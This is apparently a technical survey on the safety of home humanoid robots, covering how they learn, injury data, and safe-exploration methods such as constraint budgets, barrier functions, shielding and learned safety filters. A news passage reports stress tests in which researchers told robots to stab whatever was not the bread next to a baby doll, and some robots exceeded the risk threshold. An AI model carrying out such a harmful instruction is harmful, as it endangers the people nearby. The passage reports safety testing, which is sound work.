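# Safety of humanoid robots in domestic assistance: autonomy for learning and constraints for human protection

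## Home humanoids, how they learn and how they can hurt people

A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. Households have had robots that do a single job, such as vacuuming, for more than twenty years. Makers of home humanoids want one robot to do many jobs, such as folding laundry, loading a dishwasher, fetching a glass of water and, in care settings, helping people who can no longer do these things alone. Shipments are still small. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the total for all kinds of humanoids at about 2,500 in 2024 and cites a projection of around 82,000 for 2026.

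No manufacturer can program a home humanoid in advance for every kitchen, so the robot has to learn. Some of that learning is exploration, which means trying actions whose outcomes the robot does not yet know, to learn from the results. To protect the people nearby, some of them children or frail adults, the robot also needs constraints, which are limits that apply whatever its task. The robot must never violate a hard constraint, but it may violate a soft one, in which case the training procedure or the planner counts a penalty. Most of the technical and legal difficulty with home humanoids comes from wanting the same robot to explore and to obey constraints.

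### From a request to a movement

NEO, made by the American company 1X, is an example of a home humanoid. 1X's product page, *NEO*, gives the company's own figures of 66 pounds (30 kg) for weight, 1.4 metres per second for walking speed and 8 metres per second for hand speed. A soft polymer lattice wraps the body, covers close off the joints where fingers could get caught, and tendon-like cords move the limbs. The robot has two wide-angle cameras and four microphones. It also has to sense its own posture, an ability engineers call proprioception. Some robot hands can also sense touch. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the American company Figure, describes fingertip sensors that register three grams of force.

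The policy is the learned function that turns what the robot senses, and what someone has asked of it, into movements. In many current robots it is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the general form, which in simplified notation is

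π(A | o), with o = (I, ℓ, q) and A = (a₁, a₂, …, a_H)

Here I stands for the camera images, ℓ for the instruction, q for the robot's posture, and A for a "chunk" of the next H movements. The network assigns probabilities to possible chunks given what the robot senses at that moment. Kadam and Parsa note that most of these models use only the current time step. Such a model therefore doesn't account for a toddler who has just crawled behind the sofa, unless another component keeps track of the child.

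Suppose someone says "clear the table". In the design that 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) describes, a language model running outside the robot picks the goal out of the conversation, an encoder turns it into a list of numbers, and the policy takes those numbers as input. Figure splits the work of carrying out a goal among three networks. The slowest breaks the goal into stages, such as carrying the bowls to the counter. A faster one combines each stage with the latest images and touch readings and sets target positions for every joint 200 times a second. The third, a low-level controller, sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot upright as the weight of the bowls shifts its balance. Figure reports a four-minute dishwasher run of 61 actions without human help, but this was a company demonstration with no failure rate given.

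A legged robot of this kind is dynamically stable, meaning that its balance depends on continuous active control, so it falls if it loses power. This complicates the use of a protective stop, the usual industrial safety measure, in which a control system automatically halts a machine to prevent harm.

How quickly a policy responds also affects safety. Redwood produces outputs about five times a second, and a robot walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 28 centimetres between two of them. A newer 1X policy generates a video of the intended movement and then extracts the joint motions from it. In January, 1X (2026) reported that this policy took 11 seconds to compute five seconds of motion, all from one starting image. The plan therefore does not account for a child who walks up after that image. Something else has to protect the child, such as a safety filter, a separate component that checks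 each action the policy proposes and changes it if it would break a constraint. The filter has to run quickly, and on the robot itself, because a home internet connection can drop. In an April press release, 1X (2026) says that NEO's onboard computer handles safety-critical functions without heavy cloud computing.

The last part is the remote link, which allows teleoperation, or control of the robot by a person at a distance. For a chore NEO has not learned, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee guides it. According to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site Smartmania, the employee sees the home through the cameras in the robot's head and steers its body with a virtual-reality headset.

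### Where the learning happens

A robot can train in simulation without being given any freedom near people, and it can fall there any number of times. Figure trained its balance controller entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments with randomised conditions, to imitate over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion. But a simulator may misrepresent the real world, and this is as true of learned simulators as of hand-built ones. 1X trained a simulator to predict whether a task attempt would succeed. With little data on air fryers, the simulator showed the tray and body of the fryer as a single piece.

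Training on human video also doesn't require the robot to do anything. Kadam and Parsa report 20,000 hours of first-person video for one recent model, GR00T N1.7, and *DreamDojo* uses 44,000. 1X trained its video-based policy on 900 hours of first-person human video and used only 70 hours of robot data to adapt the model to NEO's body. But a video of a person doesn't show how the robot's own arm will move. 1X found that the real robot sometimes reached too far or not far enough even when the generated video showed a success. People have to test a physical robot to find such errors. The robot pulled a tissue from a box in 30% of attempts, and in 45% when it could use the best of eight generated videos.

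Teleoperated demonstrations bring the robot into real rooms. A person moves it through a task while the system records what the robot senses and does, and the policy learns to imitate those actions in response to similar sensor data. According to Kadam and Parsa, π₀, a widely used model, was trained on about 10,000 hours of such demonstrations. 1X gathered the data for its Redwood model in its offices and in employees' homes. The robot must be allowed to move and touch things, but it needs little freedom to experiment because a person chooses its movements. The operator's judgement acts as a safety limit, but only for hazards the cameras show.

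Learning by trial and error on the robot itself needs the most autonomy. The robot attempts a task and receives a score for the outcome, and training makes the better actions more likely. Kadam and Parsa describe a method called RECAP, which first learns to estimate how well an attempt is going, then gives the policy a measure of how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. It combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections from experts. On the hardest of its tasks, which included laundry folding and espresso making, it more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot had to fail many times to reach that result. 1X wants to move in this direction in homes, and argues that "complete and unfettered access to all parts of the world" lets its model learn from the broadest set of interactions.

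In the fifth route, fleet learning, a company collects recordings from many homes, trains a new policy centrally and sends it to every robot as an update. No single robot has to try anything beyond its chores, but the update can change behaviour in all homes at once, including homes unlike any in the data. New training can also damage old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *How to Raise a Robot* (Hemken, Kartmann and colleagues, 2023) described this problem as unsolved for deep networks and added that there is no guarantee that retraining in small steps will change only the intended behaviour.

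### How people can come to harm

A hazard is a possible source of harm, and risk combines the likelihood and severity of that harm. A bowl of hot soup is the same hazard anywhere, but it poses a much greater risk next to a high chair than in an empty kitchen. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) uses the soup example to distinguish three separate hazards from a household robot: its body, the object it carries and the contents of that object.

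A humanoid's body can hurt people by hitting them, trapping a finger or an arm, or falling on them. In *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, Wen (2026) collected 126 events involving people and humanoids and sorted them into twelve types. Falls onto a person were the most common, with 18 events, followed by blows from an arm or the torso, with 15. Crushing or pinching during a handover accounted for 12, dropped objects or tools for 11, and mishaps while stopping or restarting for 6. Half of the events came from online videos and the rest from papers and industrial reports, and all concerned industrial tasks, so the counts reflect what people film and publish rather than accident rates in homes. The timing of the warning signs probably applies better to homes. In about 73% of the accidents, at least two warning signs, such as a slipping foot and a sudden twist of the torso, overlapped within 0.5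 to 1.5 seconds, which is too fast for a parent across the room to step in.

Humanoids can also cause harm in less obvious ways, through the objects they handle. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) gives the example of a humanoid that places a can two centimetres from the edge of a table in a kindergarten. A child runs past and bumps the table, and the can falls, even though the robot's movement was flawless. The paper proposes a constraint to keep objects ten centimetres from the edge, as a buffer against children's unpredictable behaviour.

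A robot can also make a harmful care mistake without using force. Figure shows its robot picking single pills out of an organiser and pushing exactly 5 millilitres from a syringe. If a robot picks from the wrong compartment, it can give someone the wrong medicine. A robot can also hurt frail people without touching them. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) reports that caregivers, therapists and relatives worried that residents might fall while walking with a robot instead of a staff member who offers an arm to lean on, and that a sudden fright could endanger them.

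Bad instructions and poor camera images can also lead a robot to hurt someone. *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, a news report from Romania's Știrile ProTV, describes tests by a group called Robocurve. In one test, researchers placed a baby doll beside a baguette and told a robot to stab whatever was not the bread. Robots exceeded the accepted risk threshold in 27% of the tests, and in 88% when the researchers deliberately blurred the camera images. The tests were designed to provoke failure, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary use, but the increase still matters because dim light and smeared lenses are common.

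A humanoid can compromise privacy without malfunctioning. Its cameras and microphones have to run for it to work, and they can map rooms and identify faces and voices, as Mint's opinion piece *Humanoids* points out. 1X promises to blur people in the remote operator's view, but Smartmania observes that the operator could still read letters left on the table.

### Why a home is harder than a factory cell

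Factories keep many robots in work cells, closed areas with barriers that separate the machines from trained adult staff. A home robot shares the floor with residents and visitors of any age, who are not required to have training. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) contrasts structured factory settings with homes, where a robot must cope with everyday language, a wide range of unfamiliar objects and long tasks. Conditions in a home can also change from minute to minute, according to Agility Robotics' *The Realistic Pathway to Home*.

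Supervision may be the largest difference. When a robot rather than a clinician tests an older person's balance, no one is there to catch them, and *Assessing Physical Frailty and Fall-Risk Indicators with Social Robots* (2026) concludes that such use needs greater safety measures than the conventional test. Agility Robotics says its robots still fall, which it accepts inside a work cell but would not accept in a living room. Agility sells humanoids to warehouses and factories, so it has a commercial reason to say they are not ready for homes, just as 1X has one to say they are. Even so, the likely number of errors is a reason for caution. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. At 95%, the rate Agility rejects, it would make 500. Most would be harmless, such as a badly folded towel. The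 danger depends on how many happen while the robot is holding a hot pan or a child is underfoot, which an overall success rate doesn't measure.

### What more freedom buys, and what it costs

If the manufacturer lets a robot take more kinds of action in a given room, the robot meets more situations and records more kinds of outcome, which can widen its skills. 1X, for example, trains Redwood on failed attempts as well as successful ones, because successes alone cover a narrow range of situations. But nobody has tested the added actions around the family in that home.

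If the manufacturer shrinks the set of actions the robot may take, it rules out some harmful actions and many harmless ones. The robot collects no data on prohibited actions, so it cannot learn which prohibitions were unnecessary. An overly tight limit therefore tends to remain unless somebody gathers the missing evidence another way.

Hemken and colleagues, who use the example of a robot clearing a table in a care-home room, also point out that a robot could learn the constraints themselves. People would then not have to write a rule for every object, but this would mean a shift "from certain enforcement to probable observance".

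The trade-off between freedom and protection can become less severe, though. Practice makes a robot drop fewer cups, and protection can make bolder practice possible. *SafeFall* (2025) combines a network that predicts falls with a policy that softens them, and cuts peak contact forces by 68.3% compared with unprotected falls. The paper argues that researchers can then try more aggressive control. *SafeFall* protects the robot's hardware, so its effect on a person underneath would need a separate test.

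Limits also differ in what they apply to. Limits on movement cap speed or force, or set a minimum distance from people. Limits on tasks rule out whole activities, and limits on places close off rooms. According to Smartmania, cooking is disabled at first on NEO, and owners can mark rooms as forbidden. A robot barred from the bathroom cannot clean it, however. Limits on updates govern which new policies a manufacturer may install, when, and after which tests.

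Enforcing these limits requires different kinds of information. A speed cap needs little more than a measurement of the robot's own motion. A ban on cooking works only if the system recognises that warming a child's milk counts as cooking. A ban on entering a room requires the robot's position on a map to be reliable, and it doesn't protect people in the rooms that stay open. A speed cap in a separate filter still applies after the robot gets a new policy, as long as nobody alters the filter, but learned caution may be lost. Știrile ProTV reports that Google DeepMind trained its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model to recognise babies and pets. That kind of ability is part of the network that the next round of training will change.

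### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The research it can draw on is uneven. Most of the 121 studies reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) dealt with physical safety, and fewer covered cybersecurity, standards, or social and ethical questions.

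A mathematical proof can cover every case that fits its assumptions, including untested ones, but it gives no protection once an assumption fails, for instance when a child moves faster than the model allows. Contact and fall tests measure what a given robot body does to a dummy or a sensor at a given speed. Their results hold whatever the policy has learned, as long as the speed stays within the tested range, but they cannot show how often contact will occur. Planning experiments can show whether a robot chooses an action that follows a household rule, but not whether its hand then carries out that action safely.

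Robot learning experiments can measure how practice or correction changes performance on the tasks tested, usually over few attempts. 1X ran each task 30 times in its video-policy trials. Even if a robot succeeds in all 30 independent attempts, its true failure rate could be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. Field records come from real households and can reveal harms that laboratory researchers didn't anticipate. They depend on someone reporting the harm and on knowing how many hours the robots worked. Rare injuries require very many hours of records. After 10,000 hours without an injury, the true rate could still be about three per 10,000 hours, at the same confidence level.

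Standards and laws add duties for makers and a way to check whether they have met them. A safety case brings all this together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It must specify its operating conditions, meaning the places, people and tasks the claim covers. A case for a robot that folds laundry among healthy adults does not cover one that hands out pills in a care home, nor does it automatically cover the laundry robot after an update. Evidence from the old policy supports a claim about the new one only if the maker can show that the relevant behaviour has not changed.

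## Theory: what can be guaranteed while a robot learns

Every mathematical guarantee for a learning robot depends on something its makers already know. If the robot has no prior knowledge about an action, it can discover that the action is harmful only by taking it. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which an agent chooses between two actions, one with unlimited reward and the other with unlimited loss. The agent can't tell them apart in advance, so it can only guess. A home robot would face something similar if it had to lower an older person into a bath using an unfamiliar lift with two unmarked buttons.

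Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming ergodicity, which means that the learner can get from any state to any other and so can recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that a robot helicopter cannot recover on its own after a crash, and that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. In a home, a mistake may injure a person, and an older person who breaks a hip may never walk properly again.

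*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that explore enough to eventually perform optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. It proves that, because such an agent keeps trying everything, any given event will with probability 1 either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. The main example is the agent's own destruction, but the proof covers any event, including a robot scalding a child. The result applies over unlimited time and assumes that the agent never finds a way to collect near-maximal reward forever. A home robot doesn't need to be optimal in every computable environment, so the theorem is a poor guide to what such a robot would do. It does, however, rule out making a robot safe just by having it explore more thoroughly.

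### Where the prior knowledge can come from

Even a little prior knowledge can make exploration safer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and needs almost no prior knowledge to see that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger. The paper suggests human demonstrations as one way to reduce the need for exploration. Other research assumes much more knowledge. According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), some safety proofs assume that the learner knows exactly which actions cause catastrophe, while others assume that it knows a fully safe policy and periodically returns to a fresh start. A technician can provide that fresh start on a laboratory bench, but not in a living room with a family in it.

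Liaw and Plaut assume less. Their robot has a policy that works in familiar situations, and in each new situation x it either commits to that policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They also assume that similar situations have similar outcomes:

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here r is the reward for committing, ‖x − x′‖ measures how different two situations are, and L limits how quickly the reward can change between them. One good outcome therefore gives the robot more information about similar situations than about very different ones. A learner that always commits on its first try can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. If every situation is far from the familiar ones, no learner can be sure of doing well, and the robot should always abstain. Between those extremes, a cautious algorithm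 can learn where committing is worthwhile, and its average shortfall from the best possible choices approaches zero.

This result would be hard to apply to a humanoid. The bound on the shortfall grows exponentially with the number of values that describe a situation, and a camera image contains many thousands. The result also requires abstaining to be safe. It usually is for a robot vacuum, but a humanoid that is lifting a pan of boiling water, or has someone leaning on its arm, has no neutral action to fall back on.

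A person can supply the missing knowledge instead. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the learner ask a mentor what to do. They score the learner on its chance of avoiding catastrophe over its whole working life, which is the product of its chances at each step. This is much stricter than averaging those chances. For example, a robot that does 20 chores a day and avoids serious harm in 99.99% of them has about a 48% chance of getting through a year without serious harm (0.9999^7,300).

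Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner must either keep consulting the mentor or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn and advice for one situation carries over to similar ones, the robot can ask for help less and less often while its total extra risk compared with the mentor shrinks towards zero. 1X's remote operators could act as the mentor, but they make mistakes too, and the guarantee only limits the risk the robot adds to theirs.

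### A budget for average harm

When engineers train a robot by trial and error, they often express safety as a budget. The usual starting point is a Markov decision process. It describes the robot's situation as a state s, and each action a leads to a new state with some probability and earns a reward R. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost C, such as 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise, and asks for the policy π that solves

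maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] ≤ d

E is the average over everything that might happen under the policy, and d is the budget. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less.

The alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation, but the right penalty is hard to find. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Constrained Policy Optimization* with a simulated four-legged robot that earned rewards for running in a circle and incurred costs for leaving a safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

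Their own method keeps the average cost close to the budget throughout training. The robot acts under its current policy and records rewards and costs. The algorithm uses these records to estimate the rewards and costs of slightly different policies, then picks the best one whose estimated cost stays within d. It considers only policies in a "trust region" of size δ around the current one, because the estimates become unreliable further away. If the robot is so far over budget that no policy in this region would meet it, the next update only reduces the cost.

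The updates can still exceed the budget. Achiam and colleagues prove a worst-case limit on the new policy's cost:

cost ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, when the new policy rather than the old one chooses the next action. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the added term is 1,400 times ε. If the robot can incur a cost of at most 1 per time step, its total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound excludes no possible cost once ε is above about 0.07. The method did much better than this bound in simulations with a point, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid. It held the cost near its limit, while a rival method that adjusted its penalty during training sometimes overshot badly. Each simulation had only one constraint.

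A limit on the average number of collisions gives people at home only weak protection, even if the robot always meets it. At 20 tasks a day, a limit of 0.01 collisions per task permits one collision every five days, or 73 a year. The average also doesn't show who gets hit. If one task in 20 takes place near a toddler, the robot could have a collision in a fifth of those tasks and none elsewhere, and still meet the limit. Engineers can set a separate limit for tasks near children, or give more weight to a hard blow than to a brush against a sleeve. Even then, the algorithm has to observe harm to estimate how often it occurs. If the true rate is one collision per 100 tasks, a rough estimate would require several hundred tasks and several collisions.

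Setting d to zero doesn't solve the problem. A policy that gives every movement some probability will nearly always have some chance of causing a collision, so no policy would qualify.

### A limit on every movement

A control barrier function limits what the robot does at each instant. The engineer chooses a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. For a hand approaching a person, let D be the distance between them and 0.2 metres the smallest acceptable gap:

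h = D − 0.2

*Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) uses a function of the same form, distance minus a threshold, for a legged robot. To keep h from falling below zero, the controller limits how fast it can shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The gain α is 2 per second in this example. The hand can close a large gap quickly, but it must slow down as the gap narrows. If the condition holds at every moment, h at time t is at least h(0) · e^(−αt). This lower bound shrinks but never reaches zero, so a hand that starts outside the boundary never crosses it.

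If the person stands still, D shrinks at the hand's approach speed v. Then dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ 2(D − 0.2). If the person also moves towards the hand at speed u, the gap closes at v + u, and the condition becomes

v ≤ 2(D − 0.2) − u

| Distance D | Highest approach speed, person still | Highest approach speed, person moving in at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
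| 0.45 m | 0.5 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.2 m/s | −0.3 m/s (the hand must retreat) |
| 0.2 m | 0 m/s | −0.5 m/s (the hand must retreat) |

A safety filter can apply this condition to any policy. At each check, it searches for the movement closest to the policy's output that satisfies the condition. If the policy outputs a speed of 0.8 metres per second when the robot is 0.3 metres from someone standing still, the filter reduces it to 0.2 metres per second. A humanoid needs such conditions for its elbows, knees and head as well as its hands. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds them into the controller that coordinates the whole body.

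The proof assumes that the filter checks continuously. Suppose it ran five times a second, the rate at which 1X's Redwood policy produces outputs. The robot's hand is 0.3 metres from someone and approaching at the permitted 0.2 metres per second. Just after a check, the person leans in at 0.5 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 14 centimetres before the next check, leaving the hand 16 centimetres away, inside the boundary. With 100 checks a second, the gap would shrink by only 7 millimetres between checks.

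The proof also assumes that the hand can change speed instantly. Slowing down from 1.0 metre per second along the permitted curve takes a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, which a light arm can probably manage. Retreating is harder. In the example where the person leans in, the hand has to switch from approaching at 0.2 metres per second to retreating at 0.3. An arm bolted to a table can pull back, but a balancing humanoid that jerks its arm and torso backwards shifts its centre of mass and may have to step back, perhaps into a wall or another child. There may be no movement that keeps the required distance without making the robot fall. The filter then has no valid answer, so engineers must have decided beforehand which condition to drop. A light touch may well be better than a fall onto the person, but that depends on the forces involved.

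*SWAP* (2026) notes that a humanoid has to avoid collisions using movements that its body can perform and that keep it stable, and that barrier functions can be conservative. *BARE* (2026) describes a system that lets a Unitree G1 humanoid dodge incoming obstacles by moving the threatened part of its body and then recovering its balance. Reliable dodging at the shortest response times remains difficult, and the system gets the obstacles' positions from external motion-capture equipment, which homes don't have. The controller for legged robots in *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC* relaxes its barrier constraints to allow for uncertain human actions. This makes a valid movement easier to find, but it also makes a hard constraint closer to a soft one.

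### Looking further ahead

A barrier function protects people only if the robot always has a movement that satisfies it, and someone has to find such a function. Shielding and reachability analysis use a model of the robot and its surroundings to compute the situations from which the robot can still avoid danger.

Shielding suits rules about events. Suppose the oven must never be open while a child is in the kitchen, the robot needs five seconds to close the oven door, and a child in the hallway can reach the kitchen in three. If the robot opens the oven while the child is in the hallway, it hasn't yet broken the rule, but it might be unable to close the door before the child comes in. A shield therefore blocks the action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents an algorithm that builds shields from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements with words such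 as "always" and "until". In its experiments, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases learned better. Since the shield does not depend on the details of the learning algorithm, engineers can keep it when they replace the policy. The main downside, according to the paper, is that shielding needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. In the oven example, the model must include how fast a child can reach the kitchen.

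Reachability analysis does the same for continuous motion. Engineers first define a failure set, which contains the states they want to prevent, such as a hand hitting a person. A function ℓ(s) is negative inside that set and positive outside it. The analysis then computes a value V for every state:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows if the robot takes action a in state s. V(s) is therefore the lowest safety margin the robot will have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If V(s) is negative, failure is unavoidable, even though it may not have happened yet. For example, a hand that moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 centimetres to stop. If it is 10 centimetres from a person standing still in its path, it hasn't touched anyone, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. A safety filter lets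 the policy act while V is well above zero and switches to a backup policy just before V reaches zero. The backup policy picks the action that leads to the state with the highest V.

V cannot be calculated exactly for complicated robots. The standard method divides the range of each state variable into steps and computes V for every combination. With ten steps per variable, a simple model car with three variables needs 1,000 values. The simple humanoid in Achiam and colleagues' simulations had 102 variables, so it would need 10¹⁰² values. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V. The approximations may be very good, but the original proof no longer applies to them.

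### Exploring outward from known safe behaviour

Some methods let a robot start with a small set of actions known to be safe and expand that set as it learns. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied one such method, SafeOpt, to the controller settings of small drones. SafeOpt fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, that predicts the result of each untested setting along with an error range. It tests only settings that the model already classifies as safe. From these, it selects those that might beat the best result so far or reveal more safe settings, and tests the one with the most uncertain result.

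Suppose a humanoid is learning how fast it can walk with a bowl of soup. At 0.4 metres per second, the soup stays 2 centimetres below the rim. Engineers assume that this margin changes by at most 10 centimetres for each extra metre per second. Every speed up to 0.6 metres per second is then safe, so the robot tests 0.6 and finds a margin of 0.5 centimetres. That makes 0.65 safe to test. The steps get smaller, and the robot settles at about 0.7 metres per second, where the soup reaches the rim.

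Now suppose that between 0.7 and 1.0 metres per second the robot's steps match the soup's natural sloshing rhythm, but that from 1.0 to 1.4 the soup stays in the bowl again. The robot will never find this out, because every route from slow to fast walking passes through speeds that spill soup. The price of the constraint is the difference between the best safe behaviour and the best that the robot can reach without leaving the safe set:

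cost of the constraint = max f(a) over all safe a − max f(a) over reachable a

Here f(a) is the performance of setting a. On a 14-metre walk from kitchen to bedroom, the robot takes 20 seconds when it could safely take 10.

More data of the same kind cannot remove this limitation. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that SafeOpt eventually explores the whole safely reachable region to a chosen accuracy, but cannot go beyond it. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) likewise guarantees only the best option within the reachable region. *GoSafe* (2021) points out that earlier applications of SafeOpt to robot policies considered only the controller's settings and ignored the robot's state. Using the state might offer a way around the gap. A robot that watched the soup and slowed down as it rose could perhaps try the faster speeds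 without spilling, but this also requires knowing in advance that slowing down stops the sloshing in time.

Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy safe at level δ if the robot, when recalled at a random moment, could get back to its starting point with probability at least δ. Deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, which guarantees safety but sometimes excludes harmless moves. In one of their simulated landscapes, the robot can drop down cliffs but not climb steep ones. The algorithm at first rules out a safe diagonal step there because the robot can't yet see a way back, then permits it after the robot has seen more of the map.

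They also simulated a rover on a two-square-kilometre area of Mars and measured how much it learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps. It scored 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. A level of 1.0 was impossible on this terrain. Accepting a greater risk of not getting back thus increased what the rover learned almost fivefold. But a rover with no safety constraint scored only 3,214, because it soon got stuck in a crater. Some caution therefore helps a robot learn more when an accident would end its learning.

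*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines the two ideas, so the robot explores outward from known safe points and avoids places it couldn't return from. Being able to return is a sensible goal for a rover alone on Mars. In a home, the definition works only if the "state" includes the condition of the people, because a robot can knock someone over and still return to its charger. Moldovan and Abbeel add that lists of safe and unsafe actions can't fully define safety, because it can depend on how often the robot does something. For example, handing someone a painkiller may be fine at noon but dangerous if the robot does it again at one o'clock.

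### Testing the assumptions against a home

These guarantees assume that the robot can sense what is relevant to safety. In the hand example, if the cameras can misjudge distance by 10 centimetres, the filter has to subtract that error from every measurement, so the hand must stop when it appears to be 0.3 metres from someone. That extra margin is tolerable, but a child behind the sofa is a bigger problem because the filter has no distance to work with. It could treat every hidden space as if it contained a child, but a furnished room has so many hidden spaces that the robot would hardly move.

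Safety filters also require some model of how people move. If the filter assumes that people stand still, its guarantee ends when somebody takes a step. If it assumes that anyone might move towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second at any moment, the condition v ≤ 2(D − 0.2) − 1.5 stops the hand from approaching anyone closer than 95 centimetres. The robot could then never hand over a cup or help someone put on a coat, because both tasks need contact or something close to it. A useful filter therefore has to assume that people will be fairly cooperative. That is reasonable for an adult who has asked for a cup, but it may be false for a toddler or a person with dementia, so the guarantee depends as much on the robot's operating conditions as on the mathematics.

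The third assumption is that engineers can write the harm as a formula. They can do this for distance, speed and force. It's much harder for a spill, which depends on the thickness of the liquid, the shape of the container and how the robot tilts it. Some harms, such as frightening someone or giving them the wrong pill, hardly depend on the robot's movements.

### Filters for harms that are hard to specify

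*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) lets engineers define a failure, such as a spill, with example images instead of a formula. The method first trains a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. People label recorded images as failures or not, and a second network learns to recognise failure from the latent state. The system then runs an approximate reachability analysis using the world model's predictions.

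In a simulation, a robot had to pick up a block between two others without toppling them. At step 14 of one sequence, the filter's analysis detected that the blocks would fall, and they finished falling at step 28. In 50 attempts, the unfiltered policy toppled a block 36% of the time, and the filter cut this to 20% without leaving any task unfinished. A filter based on a constrained Markov decision process was very sensitive to its risk threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot toppled blocks in 28% of attempts and left 4% unfinished. With a threshold of 0.05, it toppled blocks in 22% and left 70% unfinished.

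Nakamura and colleagues also tested a real arm that lifted an open bag of Skittles. They deliberately trained a poor policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by the wrong end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the spill rate with the filter runs from about 8% to 55%. The filter still worked when the researchers changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer and contain sweets of different weights. The researchers suggest that the model recognised the new bags but couldn't predict how they would behave. Homes contain many such differences, such as that between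 a full carton of milk and a half-empty one. The researchers acknowledge that the method has no formal assurance, because each of its learned parts may contain errors.

Several newer papers examine those errors. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a filter can't distinguish a safe scene from an unsafe one if both have the same compressed, or latent, state. If the model discarded the steam above a cup, for instance, the filter would make the same decision for hot tea and cold tea. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) criticises earlier filters for relying on a single predicted future, and adds possible disturbances to the predictions. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts the filter's caution while the robot works. The system compares each prediction with what the robot then observes, uses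 the size of recent errors to form a set of plausible states, and bases its decision on the least safe of them. This method, adaptive conformal inference, controls how often errors fall outside the set over the long run. It therefore has the same weakness as a collision budget, and it can't react to a new kind of error until one has occurred.

A filter can also enforce its constraint and still cause other problems. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes filters that take their constraints as written instructions, which would suit a household with its own rules. In a block-stacking test, the robot reliably followed a rule about the order of the blocks but often couldn't finish the stack, because the filter had pushed the gripper into a position from which it could no longer grasp properly. In the hardest version, the arm also tended to hit blocks already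 in the stack, because the constraint didn't cover collisions. In other tests, the arm jittered in front of an obstacle without finishing its task. Such jittering would be a hazard if the robot were holding a full cup.

Learned filters also need examples of the harm they are supposed to prevent. For the Skittles experiment, the researchers recorded 1,000 sequences of random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 lifts that spilled sweets. They could easily do the same with milk or rice, but they can't record robots falling onto toddlers, so examples of the most serious injuries have to come from simulations and tests with dummies.

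## Contact and fall tests: physical limits on the robot's body

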